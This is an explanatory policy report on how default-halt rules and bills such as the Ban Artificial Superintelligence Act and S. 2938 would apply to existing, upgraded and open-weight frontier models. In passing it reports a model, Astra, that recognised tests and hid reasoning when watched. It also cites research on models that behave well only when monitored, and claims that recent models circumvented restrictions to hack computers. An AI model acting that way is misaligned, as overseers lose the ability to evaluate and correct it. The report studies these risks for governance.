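# How a Default-Halt Rule for Frontier AI Would Treat Deployed Models, Upgrades and Open Weights

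## What a default-halt rule is and which models already exist

A default-halt rule for frontier AI requires developers to stop developing the most capable general-purpose AI systems unless they show that continuing is safe enough. They show this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated activity with an AI system is safe enough. No such law for AI appears to be in force anywhere. Researchers set out the idea in 2024, and by late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it would bind, were calling for versions of it.

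A halt is harder to picture for models that already exist than for a model nobody has begun to train. Companies serve some existing models to the public and revise them every few months, keep others in-house, and have published many as files that anyone can download and keep.

### Who must prove what, and to whom

Under a default-halt rule, the developer bears the burden of proof. Before starting a covered activity, such as a large training run or a public release, it submits a safety case to a reviewer, which could be a government regulator or a third party licensed by the government. The reviewer judges the case against a risk level the regulator set in advance. If the reviewer accepts the case, the activity goes ahead under the conditions the case describes. If the reviewer rejects it, the developer submits nothing, or the evidence is too weak to decide, the activity stops or never starts.

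Unlike a default-halt rule, the safety policies that AI companies have written for themselves mostly let development continue until someone demonstrates a danger. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, lists commitments to halt if worrying capabilities emerge before the company has mitigations ready. A developer with poor tests may therefore continue because it has not detected those capabilities.

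The difference between a default-halt rule and one that requires proof of danger matters most when nobody knows whether a model is safe. OpenAI released a model called Astra in September 2026, and 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes the safety tests beforehand. Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. This account comes from a podcast's short retelling, so the details deserve some caution. But if it is roughly right, a rule requiring proof of danger would not have stopped the release, while a default-halt rule would have kept Astra off the market until somebody produced better evidence.

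### The 2024 papers

The idea of putting the burden of proof on developers comes from *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that they show regulators that risk stays below set limits before they develop or deploy a high-risk system. Its precedent is nuclear power, where reactor designs must be shown to have an expected frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 years. For AI, a regulator would list the kinds of harm it cares about and set a ceiling for each. The paper's illustrative ceilings are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock. It is unclear whether these apply per model, per year or per company, which a regulator with dozens of existing models to deal with would have to settle first.

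Wasil and colleagues also sorted technical evidence of safety into behavioural (what the model outputs), cognitive (what happens inside it) and developmental (how the developer trained it), and added operational evidence such as information security and emergency planning. In their view, outputs alone are weak evidence because a model may behave well only while it is being watched. To test whether a developer could detect this, they proposed training some models to follow instructions and others to follow them only when monitored. The developer would then have to tell the two kinds apart on inputs where their outputs are identical, using only tools that read the models' internals. In 2024 they knew of no research on model internals that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, so a regulator who had insisted on such evidence then would probably have stopped every developer.

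*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a safety case for a frontier AI system would contain. Safety cases developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport. Regulators in those industries had checked designs against fixed rules, but accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt that this got developers to think through the safety of the whole system. A safety case has an objective (the level of safety to be reached), an argument that the system reaches it, evidence for the argument, and a scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). The system is assumed to be unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

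Their worked sketch illustrates the scale of the task with an imaginary model trained with 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations, the usual measure of training compute) and open to anyone with a free account. The developer aims to show that the probability of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million per year. The developer argues that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried, because it falls short of certain dangerous capabilities. The evidence includes evaluation results, reports from outside attackers hired to break the safeguards, and a forecast of how much the model will improve after release. The forecast allows for a year of improvement in prompting and surrounding software, plus some further training. Once the improvements exceed this allowance, the developer must write a new case.

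Buhl and colleagues did not tie any of this to a legal halt. They thought safety cases could serve a company's own board as well as a regulator. They also reported that critics say safety cases give false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners believe they do. With AI, the worry is that a company will write whatever passes. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a limit on a measured quantity is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has the same concern about mandatory risk reports and asks who would audit them. Both objections seem right, and they mean that a default-halt rule depends heavily on the reviewer, because it becomes only a paperwork requirement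 if the reviewer accepts every case.

By the end of November 2026 the companies had taken up parts of the idea. OpenAI proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to move past each successive capability threshold. In an essay that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed five principles for legislation. One of them, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, is to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without matching gains in safety.

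Both proposals apply only at thresholds, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a general stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would instead outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). On OpenAI's side, the least developed part is who would verify safety. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed common limits a week earlier without specifying the safety milestone that would lift them or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

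### The life of a model

A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with the software that runs it. In the first training run, called pretraining, the developer adjusts those numbers until the model predicts text well. Control is simplest just before this run, because there is no model yet to steal, leak or misuse, and because the run needs many chips in places that an inspector can find. Anthropic made a voluntary stop at this point when it moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment. WPXI reports that the company will wait longer if progress by then is unsatisfactory.

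Post-training comes next and covers all the training after that first large run, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights based on its successes and failures. In November, OpenAI published several years of its models' perplexity scores, which measure how well a model predicts the next piece of text after pretraining. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, though they were released almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to models that reason at length, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text, and pretraining has improved again since GPT-5.3. Still, if Zvi is right, a halt on large first runs alone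 would not have prevented most of those years' gains. A rule meant to cover post-training needs a checkpoint there as well, or at least monitoring.

The developer then deploys the model internally, which means making it available for real use by the developer's own staff and systems. Outsiders may not know the model exists, so control at this stage depends on the company or on someone with access to it. OpenAI says it introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation for Astra before wider internal deployment. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a markedly more capable model may help improve its successors, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days. InfoCom describes it as planned, while Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety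 and Security* reports that it is already under way.

Developers can release a model to the public in two ways. With a served model, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls or rents, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can log those requests, refuse some of them, and change the model or switch it off at any time. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them, alter them by further training and share the result. The developer's filters and monitoring don't cover those copies, and nobody can recall them. A developer therefore keeps control of a served model for as long as it runs the model, but loses dependable control of an open-weight model on publication. Anyone who steals a served model's weights can use them as they would an open-weight model's. Security of the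 weights was one of Anthropic's two reasons for its delay.

Developers usually keep changing the models they serve after release. They apply more post-training or improve the scaffolding, which is the software around a model (tools, memory, loops that let it work alone for hours) that changes what it can do without changing its weights. Each upgrade gives a regulator another chance to ask for evidence, if the regulator hears about it. When a company retires a model, it stops serving it, but the weights remain on the company's disks unless someone deletes them, and staff could keep using the old model or build a new one from it.

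Which of these points a rule picks matters a lot. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing the frontier" to mean moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed in a jurisdiction. A default-halt rule with a checkpoint before training does this, because the date of development depends on when a reviewer accepts the case. A rule with a checkpoint only at public release does not pace the frontier in this sense, since capabilities keep growing while a release is on hold, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes of longer holds.

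### The models a rule would find in place

Any such rule needs a cut-off date, the day that separates existing models from new ones. An existing model is one whose training was finished before that date, whether or not the developer had released it. A model still in training on that day counts as new, even if the run began earlier. At the end of 2026 a rule would have to deal with six groups, the first made up of these unfinished models and the other five of existing ones:

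- Models in training. Anthropic's next model is about to join this group, with pretraining due to begin in January. A cut-off date in December would put the whole run under the new rule, and one a few weeks into the run would catch the model half-made, which is the more awkward case.
- Finished but unreleased models. OpenAI's perplexity graph includes what Zvi calls the company's "next internal model", beyond GPT-6.2. It is the nearest public example, though a pretraining score does not settle whether post-training is complete.
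- Models at work inside the company. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI reports that METR's researchers put much of this down to help from AI itself.
- Models served to the public. Google's Gemini Neon is a recent one, and Zvi, in *AI #196*, reports remarkably positive feedback from users.
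- Models under upgrade. OpenAI followed September's Astra with Astra 6.2 in November. The version number alone does not reveal whether the company altered the earlier weights or trained new ones.
- Open-weight models. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and copies downloaded then work as well as they ever did. Age takes nothing out of this group.

The groups overlap, because a company can serve a model to the public, use it in its own research and prepare its next upgrade at the same time. A rule might reasonably allow the first and forbid the second. 80,000 Hours says companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people could still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini exactly as they do today. That is possible only if the rule lets existing models continue, and users would stop getting the upgrades they have come to expect. For each group, the rule has to specify which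 models must stop, which may continue, and on what evidence.

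## How the wording of the rule decides what is covered

A default-halt rule has to specify which activity it halts and which models it applies to. Both choices affect which existing models the rule covers, sometimes in ways the drafters may not have intended. A rule against training doesn't cover models that have already been trained, while a rule against use could shut down a chatbot that people already rely on. If the rule applies only above a certain amount of training compute, it doesn't cover a model trained with less, however dangerous that model turns out to be.

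Four proposals show how much coverage can vary with the wording. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) is before Congress. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938) is an older Senate bill. OpenAI issued safety-case guidelines on 28 September 2026, and Amodei published his outline for legislation on 30 November. A missing word matters more in a bill than in a company document or an essay, because a court would have to apply the bill's definitions.

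### Which act stops

A rule could halt the start of training, the continuation of a run, the modification of a finished model, its deployment, the distribution of copies, or its use. A halt on starting training doesn't affect existing models and may not affect runs already under way. A halt on continuing runs would stop those too. A halt on modification lets people keep using the models they have but prevents upgrades. A halt on deployment keeps finished models off the market, and a halt on distribution removes open-weight files from download sites. A halt on use covers all use, including by the developer's own staff and by anyone with a copy on a hard drive.

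Whether a rule covers an existing model depends largely on whether the developer is still doing what the rule forbids. A developer publishes weights only once, so a rule against publication comes too late for a model like gpt-oss-120b. To serve a model, however, the developer has to keep computers running every day. A rule against "deploying" might cover that daily service or only the launch, and a company with a popular product would argue that it covers only the launch.

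The wording of S. 2938 leaves some cases unclear. In the bill's text, as Congress.wiki reproduces it, a developer deploys an advanced system when it sells the system, releases it or lets anyone use it "outside the custody of the developer". The definition expressly includes open-source releases. The word "custody" seems to exclude internal use, since nobody outside the developer has access to the model. Models that customers use remotely are harder to classify, because the weights stay on the developer's computers and only the answers go out. The sensible reading is that giving outsiders access counts as deployment wherever the computers are, since otherwise the bill would miss the most common way of selling AI. But the definition also refers to "an action taken" by the developer, and it is unclear whether leaving an old service running is such an action.

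Broad definitions also have odd results. Buhl and colleagues count fine-tuning and applying safeguards as development, which makes sense in a paper about what a safety case should address. But a halt that used this definition would stop a company from adding a safeguard to a model it already serves. Their definition of deployment would work better in a halt, because it includes applying a system to certain real-world tasks and so could cover an engineer who uses an unreleased model to write the company's code.

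### Compute, capability and company size

Both bills use training compute to identify advanced models, but their thresholds differ. S. 2938 covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to a summary by the bill-tracking site CongressDocket. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act sets the threshold for its pause at 10^25. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is therefore above the Act's threshold but below that of S. 2938.

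Compute is a convenient test. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, so a regulator can apply the test before training, when there is no model to examine. A company can also quickly list its existing models above the threshold from its records, without testing any of them.

It is less clear which training operations count toward the threshold. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 operations on the first large run and 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning afterwards. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the Ban Act's threshold, but neither run reaches it alone. Press accounts of the bill don't explain whether operations from separate runs are added together. If only the first run counts, a rule could miss the later training that Zvi credits with most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

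Better scaffolding can also make an existing model more capable without adding to its training compute. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives the small model some of the large one's abilities with much less compute. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers a shrinking share of dangerous models as methods improve.

Legislators can try to keep up by moving the threshold. Under the House version of the Ban Act, the head of the new AI department would adjust it every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. S. 2938 allows a different definition only if the Secretary of Energy writes a rule and Congress approves it. Either way, moving the threshold changes the status of models that nobody has modified. Lowering it from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 would freeze models that developers had been free to change.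 Raising it to 10^26 would let a developer resume work on a model that had been frozen for a year, with no new evidence that the model is safe.

A capability test directly measures the abilities that worry people, such as whether a model can help design a biological weapon. It can catch a small model that a compute threshold would miss and exempt a large but harmless one. But somebody has to do the testing, and before training there is no model to test, so a regulator would have to rely on a forecast. After training, the result depends on how hard the testers try and on whether the model behaves normally when watched, which was already in doubt with Astra. A model that passes in January may fail in June because someone has found a better way to prompt it.

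That last feature makes a capability test much more retroactive than a compute test. A compute test settles an existing model's status on the cut-off date, unless somebody moves the threshold or trains the model further. Under a capability test, a new finding about what an existing model can do could change its status at any time. This is good for safety but hard on anyone who has built a business on a particular model.

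Some proposals base coverage on the developer instead. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, is not a halt rule, but the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists "large frontier developer" as a defined term, separate from "frontier developer" and "frontier model". A size test spares small firms the cost of compliance, which is reasonable when the duty is to write reports. It suits a halt poorly because the same weights would be covered at a large company and exempt at a small one. A large developer could license a finished model to a start-up, and people who would never count as large developers already have open-weight models.

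Compute seems to be the better test before training, and capability the better test once a model exists. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses both tests but applies them to different activities.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced H.R. 10538 the next day. The Senate bill went to the Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee and the House bill to Oversight and Government Reform. After the midterm elections, Landes reported in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both bills were still in committee in November.

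The elections improved the bills' prospects somewhat. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, described them as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats then won both chambers on 3 November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original House sponsors, called for a pause on the first day of the new session. However, if neither bill passes before this Congress ends, both will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January. President Trump could also veto either bill, and The Standard notes that his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release.

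Three parts of the Act matter for existing models: an immediate pause, a federal approval system that replaces the pause, and a permanent ban. The descriptions below are based on the sponsors' summaries and press accounts of the bill.

Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, takes the pause's compute threshold from the official section-by-section summary, which defines an advanced AI system as one trained on 10^25 or more operations. The Standard gives the same figure for the House bill and adds that the operations may be integer or floating-point. Landes writes "more than" 10^25, which would change coverage only for a model trained on exactly 10^25 operations.

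The Standard also reports that during the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Released models therefore seem to remain available but could not be changed. Other accounts fit this reading without confirming it. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* concludes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports Casar's assurance that it would not pause all AI systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that similarly aims to halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current applications.

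A freeze blocks repairs as well as improvements. If users discover that a released model will help them plan an attack, the company would naturally want to fine-tune it to refuse, but the pause would apparently forbid this. Putting a filter in front of the model may well count as a modification too, because the bill regulates "systems", which could include the filters and other software around the weights. None of the press accounts mention an exception for safety fixes. The bill needs one, preferably narrow enough that companies can't pass off an ordinary upgrade as a fix.

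The pause could also last a long time. According to Stan, it would start at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. The press accounts give no deadline for either condition. An administration that disliked the law could prolong the pause by leaving posts unfilled, or end it sooner by rushing out weak rules.

After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call reports that companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. A company could serve its released models throughout the pause without permission, but because the charter requirement covers selling as well as building, it would need a charter to keep selling access to them afterwards. It is less clear whether each old model would need its own approval,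 since its public deployment happened years before.

The Act permanently bans superintelligence and systems with what the bill calls superintelligence precursor characteristics. Roll Call lists three: the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong news report, adds evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. The ban depends on what a system can do, so the 10^25 threshold may not matter here.

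The ban also prohibits a broader range of acts. Tom's Guide lists developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing superintelligence. HK01 adds possessing and funding it, and applies the prohibition to precursor systems. If HK01 is right, the ban could cover some of the models that the pause leaves in use. The sponsors' announcement, as reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, also suggests this. It claims that recent AI models have already circumvented restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI, and these abilities are very close to items on the precursor list. Read literally, "the capacity to deceive humans" might cover almost any capable chatbot.

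So existing models stay available under the pause, but may not under the Act as a whole. That depends largely on how strong a characteristic must be before the ban applies. A chatbot that can tell a convincing lie in a game and one that hides its abilities from its developer both deceive humans, though the sponsors presumably meant the second.

The press accounts contain nothing specific about weights that people have already downloaded. If the reported ban on fine-tuning covered systems applies to everyone, it would bind anyone with a copy as well as the original developer. The reported ban on possession would make it illegal even to keep a copy of a model with precursor characteristics. Tom's Guide reports that the department could order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative. The department could enforce such an order on a company's servers, but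 on private copies only where it knows who has them.

The penalties make the unclear points more important. According to The Standard, people who recklessly breach certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others a 10-year ban from the industry. A company's lawyers might well respond by treating every doubtful act as prohibited. Companies could then withdraw or freeze more models than the Act's drafters intended.

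### "Can easily be modified to exhibit"

The definition of superintelligence appears to have narrowed between the bill's announcement and its introduction. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced the forthcoming bill on 3 September. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar summarised what it would prohibit, counting as superintelligence any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities equal to or better than a person's over a broad range of tasks.

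The announcement of 23 September describes an AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains. This description no longer covers systems that only match humans, replaces "a broad range" with "most", and omits the earlier wording about modification. A separate branch of the definition still covers systems able to disempower humanity, and the later version adds the destruction of humanity.

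It is less certain whether the bill itself drops the modification clause. Stan, who describes the definition from the bill text, doesn't mention the clause, and neither do the Associated Press or The Standard. These omissions are decent evidence that the bill drops it, but a reporter summarizing a legal definition in one sentence could easily have left it out.

The clause would matter a great deal for existing models, especially open-weight ones, because it requires a regulator to consider what a system could do after someone else has worked on it, as well as what it does now. A finished model could fall short of the definition but meet it after a month of reinforcement learning. Under the September summary, that model might count as superintelligence as soon as its initial training ended, and publishing its weights would then release a prohibited system to the public. Under the later description,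 it would be legal until somebody did the extra training.

What the rule covers then depends on how "easily" is defined. A modification that takes OpenAI a month might be impossible for a university laboratory now but easy for it in two years. A workable clause would need a numerical limit on what counts as easy modification, such as less than 1% of the original training compute, or a set amount of time with a set amount of hardware. Without one, a developer could not tell whether its own model was legal. Still, a rule that ignores modification altogether is too easy to satisfy, because a developer can stop just below the threshold and leave the last step to its customers.

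The precursor ban, which the September summary does not mention, may have some of the same effect. It covers systems short of superintelligence, so it could apply to a model before it reaches that level, without anyone having to predict what a modified version would do.

### OpenAI's guidelines and Amodei's outline

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September apply at a different point, calling for documentation before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This puts a checkpoint in the middle of post-training, which a rule about first training runs or public release would not do. It is a good place for a checkpoint because the developer already has a model to test and can still stop before the run makes it more capable.

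The provision has very little effect on existing models, because a finished model has no training run to continue. Its effect also depends on what counts as the end of a run. A developer that stops a run and later starts another from the same weights has arguably not continued the first run, even though the model keeps improving. One company's guidelines also don't bind other companies, and the company can rewrite them.

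OpenAI's earlier *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has a different scope. It takes its definition of covered models from California's frontier AI transparency law and the EU AI Act. Its risk processes apply to covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally. They apply to internal models only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. A model that has finished reinforcement learning but has not yet been deployed externally could therefore fall outside the September provision and largely outside the May framework.

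Amodei's outline would cover much of that gap. He proposes an assessment before training or before internal deployment, so the developer would have to justify the model before its own staff could use it. S. 2938, which applies a custody test, does not require this. He also proposes a separate waiting period before a model may help build its successors, but that period would begin later in the model's life.

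A rule that requires an assessment before an act does not obviously cover acts already under way. If a training run began in January and the law takes effect in March, it is too late for an assessment before training, and the developer could argue that it may finish the run. It could make the same argument about a model that staff started using in February. Amodei's opposition to a general stop suggests that he would let such models continue, but this is an inference. His outline also leaves open how to set the thresholds. If they are based on capabilities, the assessment before training has to rely on a forecast of what the model will be able to do, and a developer keen to start has a strong incentive to underestimate it.

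### The proposals side by side

The table shows whether these proposals would cover the obvious next step for each of the six groups of models that would already exist when a rule took effect. Those steps are finishing the training, releasing the model, continuing to use it inside the company, continuing to serve it, completing the upgrade, and continuing to copy and run the published weights. "Covered" means that the proposal would forbid the step or make it conditional on documentation, assessment or approval. The entries are for models that meet the proposal's own threshold or capability test and, if still in training, have reached reinforcement learning.

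| Proposal | In training | Finished, unreleased | Used inside the company | Served to the public | Under upgrade | Open weights already out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Act: pause | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Not covered | Covered | Unclear |
| Ban Act: approval after the pause | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Covered | Covered | Unclear |
| Ban Act: ban on precursor systems | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
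| OpenAI's September provision on reinforcement learning | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear | Not covered |
| Amodei's outline | Unclear | Covered | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Not covered |
| S. 2938 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Unclear | Unclear | Not covered |

The row for precursor systems looks the strictest but is the least certain, because it relies on HK01's account that the ban includes possession, and because every cell would change to "not covered" for a model without the listed characteristics. Depending on how strict its test for those characteristics is, a regulator could use the row to withdraw half the market or might never use it.

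It is unclear whether three of the proposals cover upgrades, because a rule against training or release may or may not treat an altered model as a new one. Under S. 2938, for instance, a developer that replaces one version of a served model with another could be providing access to a new system or continuing access to the old one. The bill does cover third parties who alter a model. CongressDocket's summary includes anyone modifying an advanced system for commerce in the definition of a developer, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, another guide to the bill, includes those who substantially modify or own one. A company that fine-tuned an open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations and sold access to the result would probably have to comply, even though the bill did not cover the original release.

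### One finished model under each proposal

Suppose a developer trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and finished post-training two weeks before the cut-off date. It had planned to give the model to staff the following week and to the public two months later. Nobody outside the company has used the model.

Under the Ban Act's pause, the company may not release the model publicly or fine-tune it while waiting, because the model is above 10^25 and unreleased. It is unclear whether staff may use it. Roll Call's account of the later approval stage refers to "public deployment", which suggests that internal use might be allowed, while The Standard reports only that companies could not deploy unreleased systems. If internal use is allowed, the company earns nothing from customers on its best model during the pause, but its staff can use the model to design experiments and write software for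 later work. If internal use counts as deployment, the company can only store the model until the pause ends.

Once the pause ends, the company needs a charter and final approval for the release. It can't submit a plan before development, as required, because it finished the model before the department existed. The department would have to accept a plan written afterwards, or waive the plan and judge the model on test results alone. Waiving it would be more honest, since a plan written for a finished model can only describe what the developer has already done.

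The precursor ban could remove the model before then. Suppose the company's own tests show that the model gives real help with designing a biological weapon. By HK01's account, the company would be in breach just by possessing the model, even if no one ever used it. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which would normally mean further training. But the pause forbids modifying the model, and the department may have no staff to supervise this in the first months. Unless the bill has an exception that the press accounts have missed, deleting the weights might be the company's only clearly lawful option. A company that expects this would have a reason not to run the tests.

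OpenAI's September provision would not affect the model as it stands, because the model's reinforcement learning is over. The company could give the model to staff and then to the public without producing the documentation that a continuing run requires. If the company did another round of reinforcement learning before release, it might have to document that round, depending on whether it counted as continuing the old run.

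Amodei's outline would apply the following week, when the company wanted to give the model to its staff. The company would need an assessment first if the model crossed thresholds that he has yet to specify. Of all the proposals, this one is the clearest on internal use. It would not require the company to go back and assess the completed training.

S. 2938 would not cover the model, because 5 × 10^25 operations is half the compute needed to count as an advanced system. The company could publish the weights immediately. If the company had used 2 × 10^26 operations, it would have to comply with the bill before selling access or releasing the weights. Its staff could still use the model immediately, because the model would not have left the company's custody.

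## Exempting existing models

The simplest option for a default-halt rule is to exempt existing models, which lawyers call grandfathering. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, describes grandfathering as the most common kind of vintage-differentiated regulation, which sets stricter standards for products and factories that enter the market later. He found examples throughout US law, including rules on air and water pollution, car safety and building codes. Legislators drafting an AI rule would therefore have many precedents, including several that had bad results.

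### Four kinds of exemption

Suppose a company released a model in June and the rule has a cut-off date in December. Under a full exemption, the company can keep serving the model, fine-tune it, connect it to new tools and publish its weights without ever writing a safety case. A fixed-term exemption allows the same things until a set date, perhaps two years later. After that, the company must have an accepted safety case or withdraw the model.

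An exemption that covers use but not changes applies to the model only as it stood in December. The company can serve that version indefinitely but needs a safety case to train it further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act's pause reportedly works like this, except that nobody could get a change approved until the pause ended. The European Union's AI Act has a milder version for high-risk systems, such as those that identify people remotely from their faces. Those already on the market stay exempt from most of the Act until their makers significantly change the design.

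The exemption can also end when new evidence of danger appears. For existing models, this puts the burden of proof back on whoever suspects a danger, and it gives the company a reason not to look for the evidence.

A rule can combine these approaches, for example by letting companies use unchanged models for two years unless evidence of danger turns up sooner. The drafters also have to decide whether a model qualifies if its training finished before the cut-off date, or only if it was released to the public before that date.

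### The case for exemption

One argument for exempting existing models is that people already depend on them. Businesses have built products on them, and a bill that threatened to switch them off would lose a lot of support. Casar addressed this concern when he and Sanders presented their bill, saying "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). But ChatGPT is a product that OpenAI has run on a long series of models, so Casar's promise would hold even if the company withdrew its newest model and went back to an older one. Dependence is a good reason to keep some adequate service running and to give customers time to move, but a weaker reason to exempt any particular set of weights permanently.

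Another argument for exempting existing models is that their developers could not have known what the rule would require. Hsu (2006), in *What's Old Is New*, reports the same reasoning about power plants in the United States. Supporters of exempting existing plants thought that a sudden change would upset owners' expectations and discourage investment, and that installing pollution controls was much cheaper during construction than afterwards.

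Two reasons for exempting existing products, that their makers had no warning and that retrofitting is expensive, don't apply very well to AI. By the time a developer finishes a model in December 2026, proposals will have been public for two years and a bill will have been in Congress for three months. Adding a safety case to a finished model is also easier than adding a filter to an existing chimney, because most of the tests need a finished model anyway. It becomes expensive mainly if the model fails the tests, since fixing it may require more training.

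Stavins notes that an exemption hardly looks fair to newcomers, who face the stricter standard. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, conclude that fairness cannot justify exemptions without significant limits. People who could be harmed by a model also have a claim to fair treatment, and they never agreed to the old rules. If legislators think a developer deserves compensation for the change, they could give it time or money instead of an exemption.

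The shortage of reviewers is probably the best argument for exempting existing models, at least for the first year. A new regulator would have few people able to judge a safety case, and a queue full of old models would delay its work on new and more capable ones. However, this justifies delaying the old models' review, but not exempting them permanently. The queue would also be fairly short, with dozens of models in it.

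The remaining argument is that a record of use is evidence of safety. Millions of people have used some of these models for a year or more without a catastrophe, and no laboratory test can match that record. The strength of this evidence depends on how rare catastrophes are. If they happen at random at an average rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−rt). That chance falls to 5% when rt is about 3, so a clean record of t years rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 3/t per year.

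After one year, then, a clean record rules out only rates above about three catastrophes a year, and nobody expected a rate that high. The imaginary developer in Buhl and colleagues' sketch had to show that the probability of catastrophe was below one in ten million per year. The developer would need about 30 million years of clean record to show that from the record alone.

A record is much better evidence about common failures. If a model has answered a billion requests without making a certain mistake, it probably makes that mistake fewer than three times in a billion. This assumes that somebody would have noticed the mistake and that future requests will resemble past ones. Attackers and new scaffolding undermine the second assumption. A finished but unreleased model has no public record.

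Only the last of these arguments is about danger, and even that one depends on use rather than age. A model does not become safe by getting older. The Cato Institute likewise finds no scientific or public health reason to exempt old sources of air pollution, because "emissions are emissions regardless of their origin". Older models tend to be less capable, which is a fair reason to worry about them less. But a cut-off date is a crude measure of capability, since it would exempt even the most capable model in the world if its training ended the day before. An exemption with a capability limit would avoid this.

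### The rush before the cut-off date

An exemption gives developers a reason to hurry. Suppose Congress announces in March that models finished by 1 September will be exempt, and a developer has a run due to end in mid-October. If the alternative is an indefinite wait, exemption could be worth billions of dollars. The developer can move chips from other projects to this run, or stop six weeks early and accept a slightly weaker model. If the exemption also requires a public release by 1 September, the developer has to shorten the period between training and release, when much of the safety testing happens.

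By September, the exempt group would include some of the newest models and some of the least tested. Frontier models would also be more capable when the halt began than if the developers had kept to their original schedules.

The type of exemption affects which training developers rush to finish. Under a full exemption, a developer needs to finish only enough training for the model to count as existing, because it can train the model further afterwards. If the exemption covers use but not changes, the developer has to finish all the training it will want for years, so it has reason to rush post-training as well.

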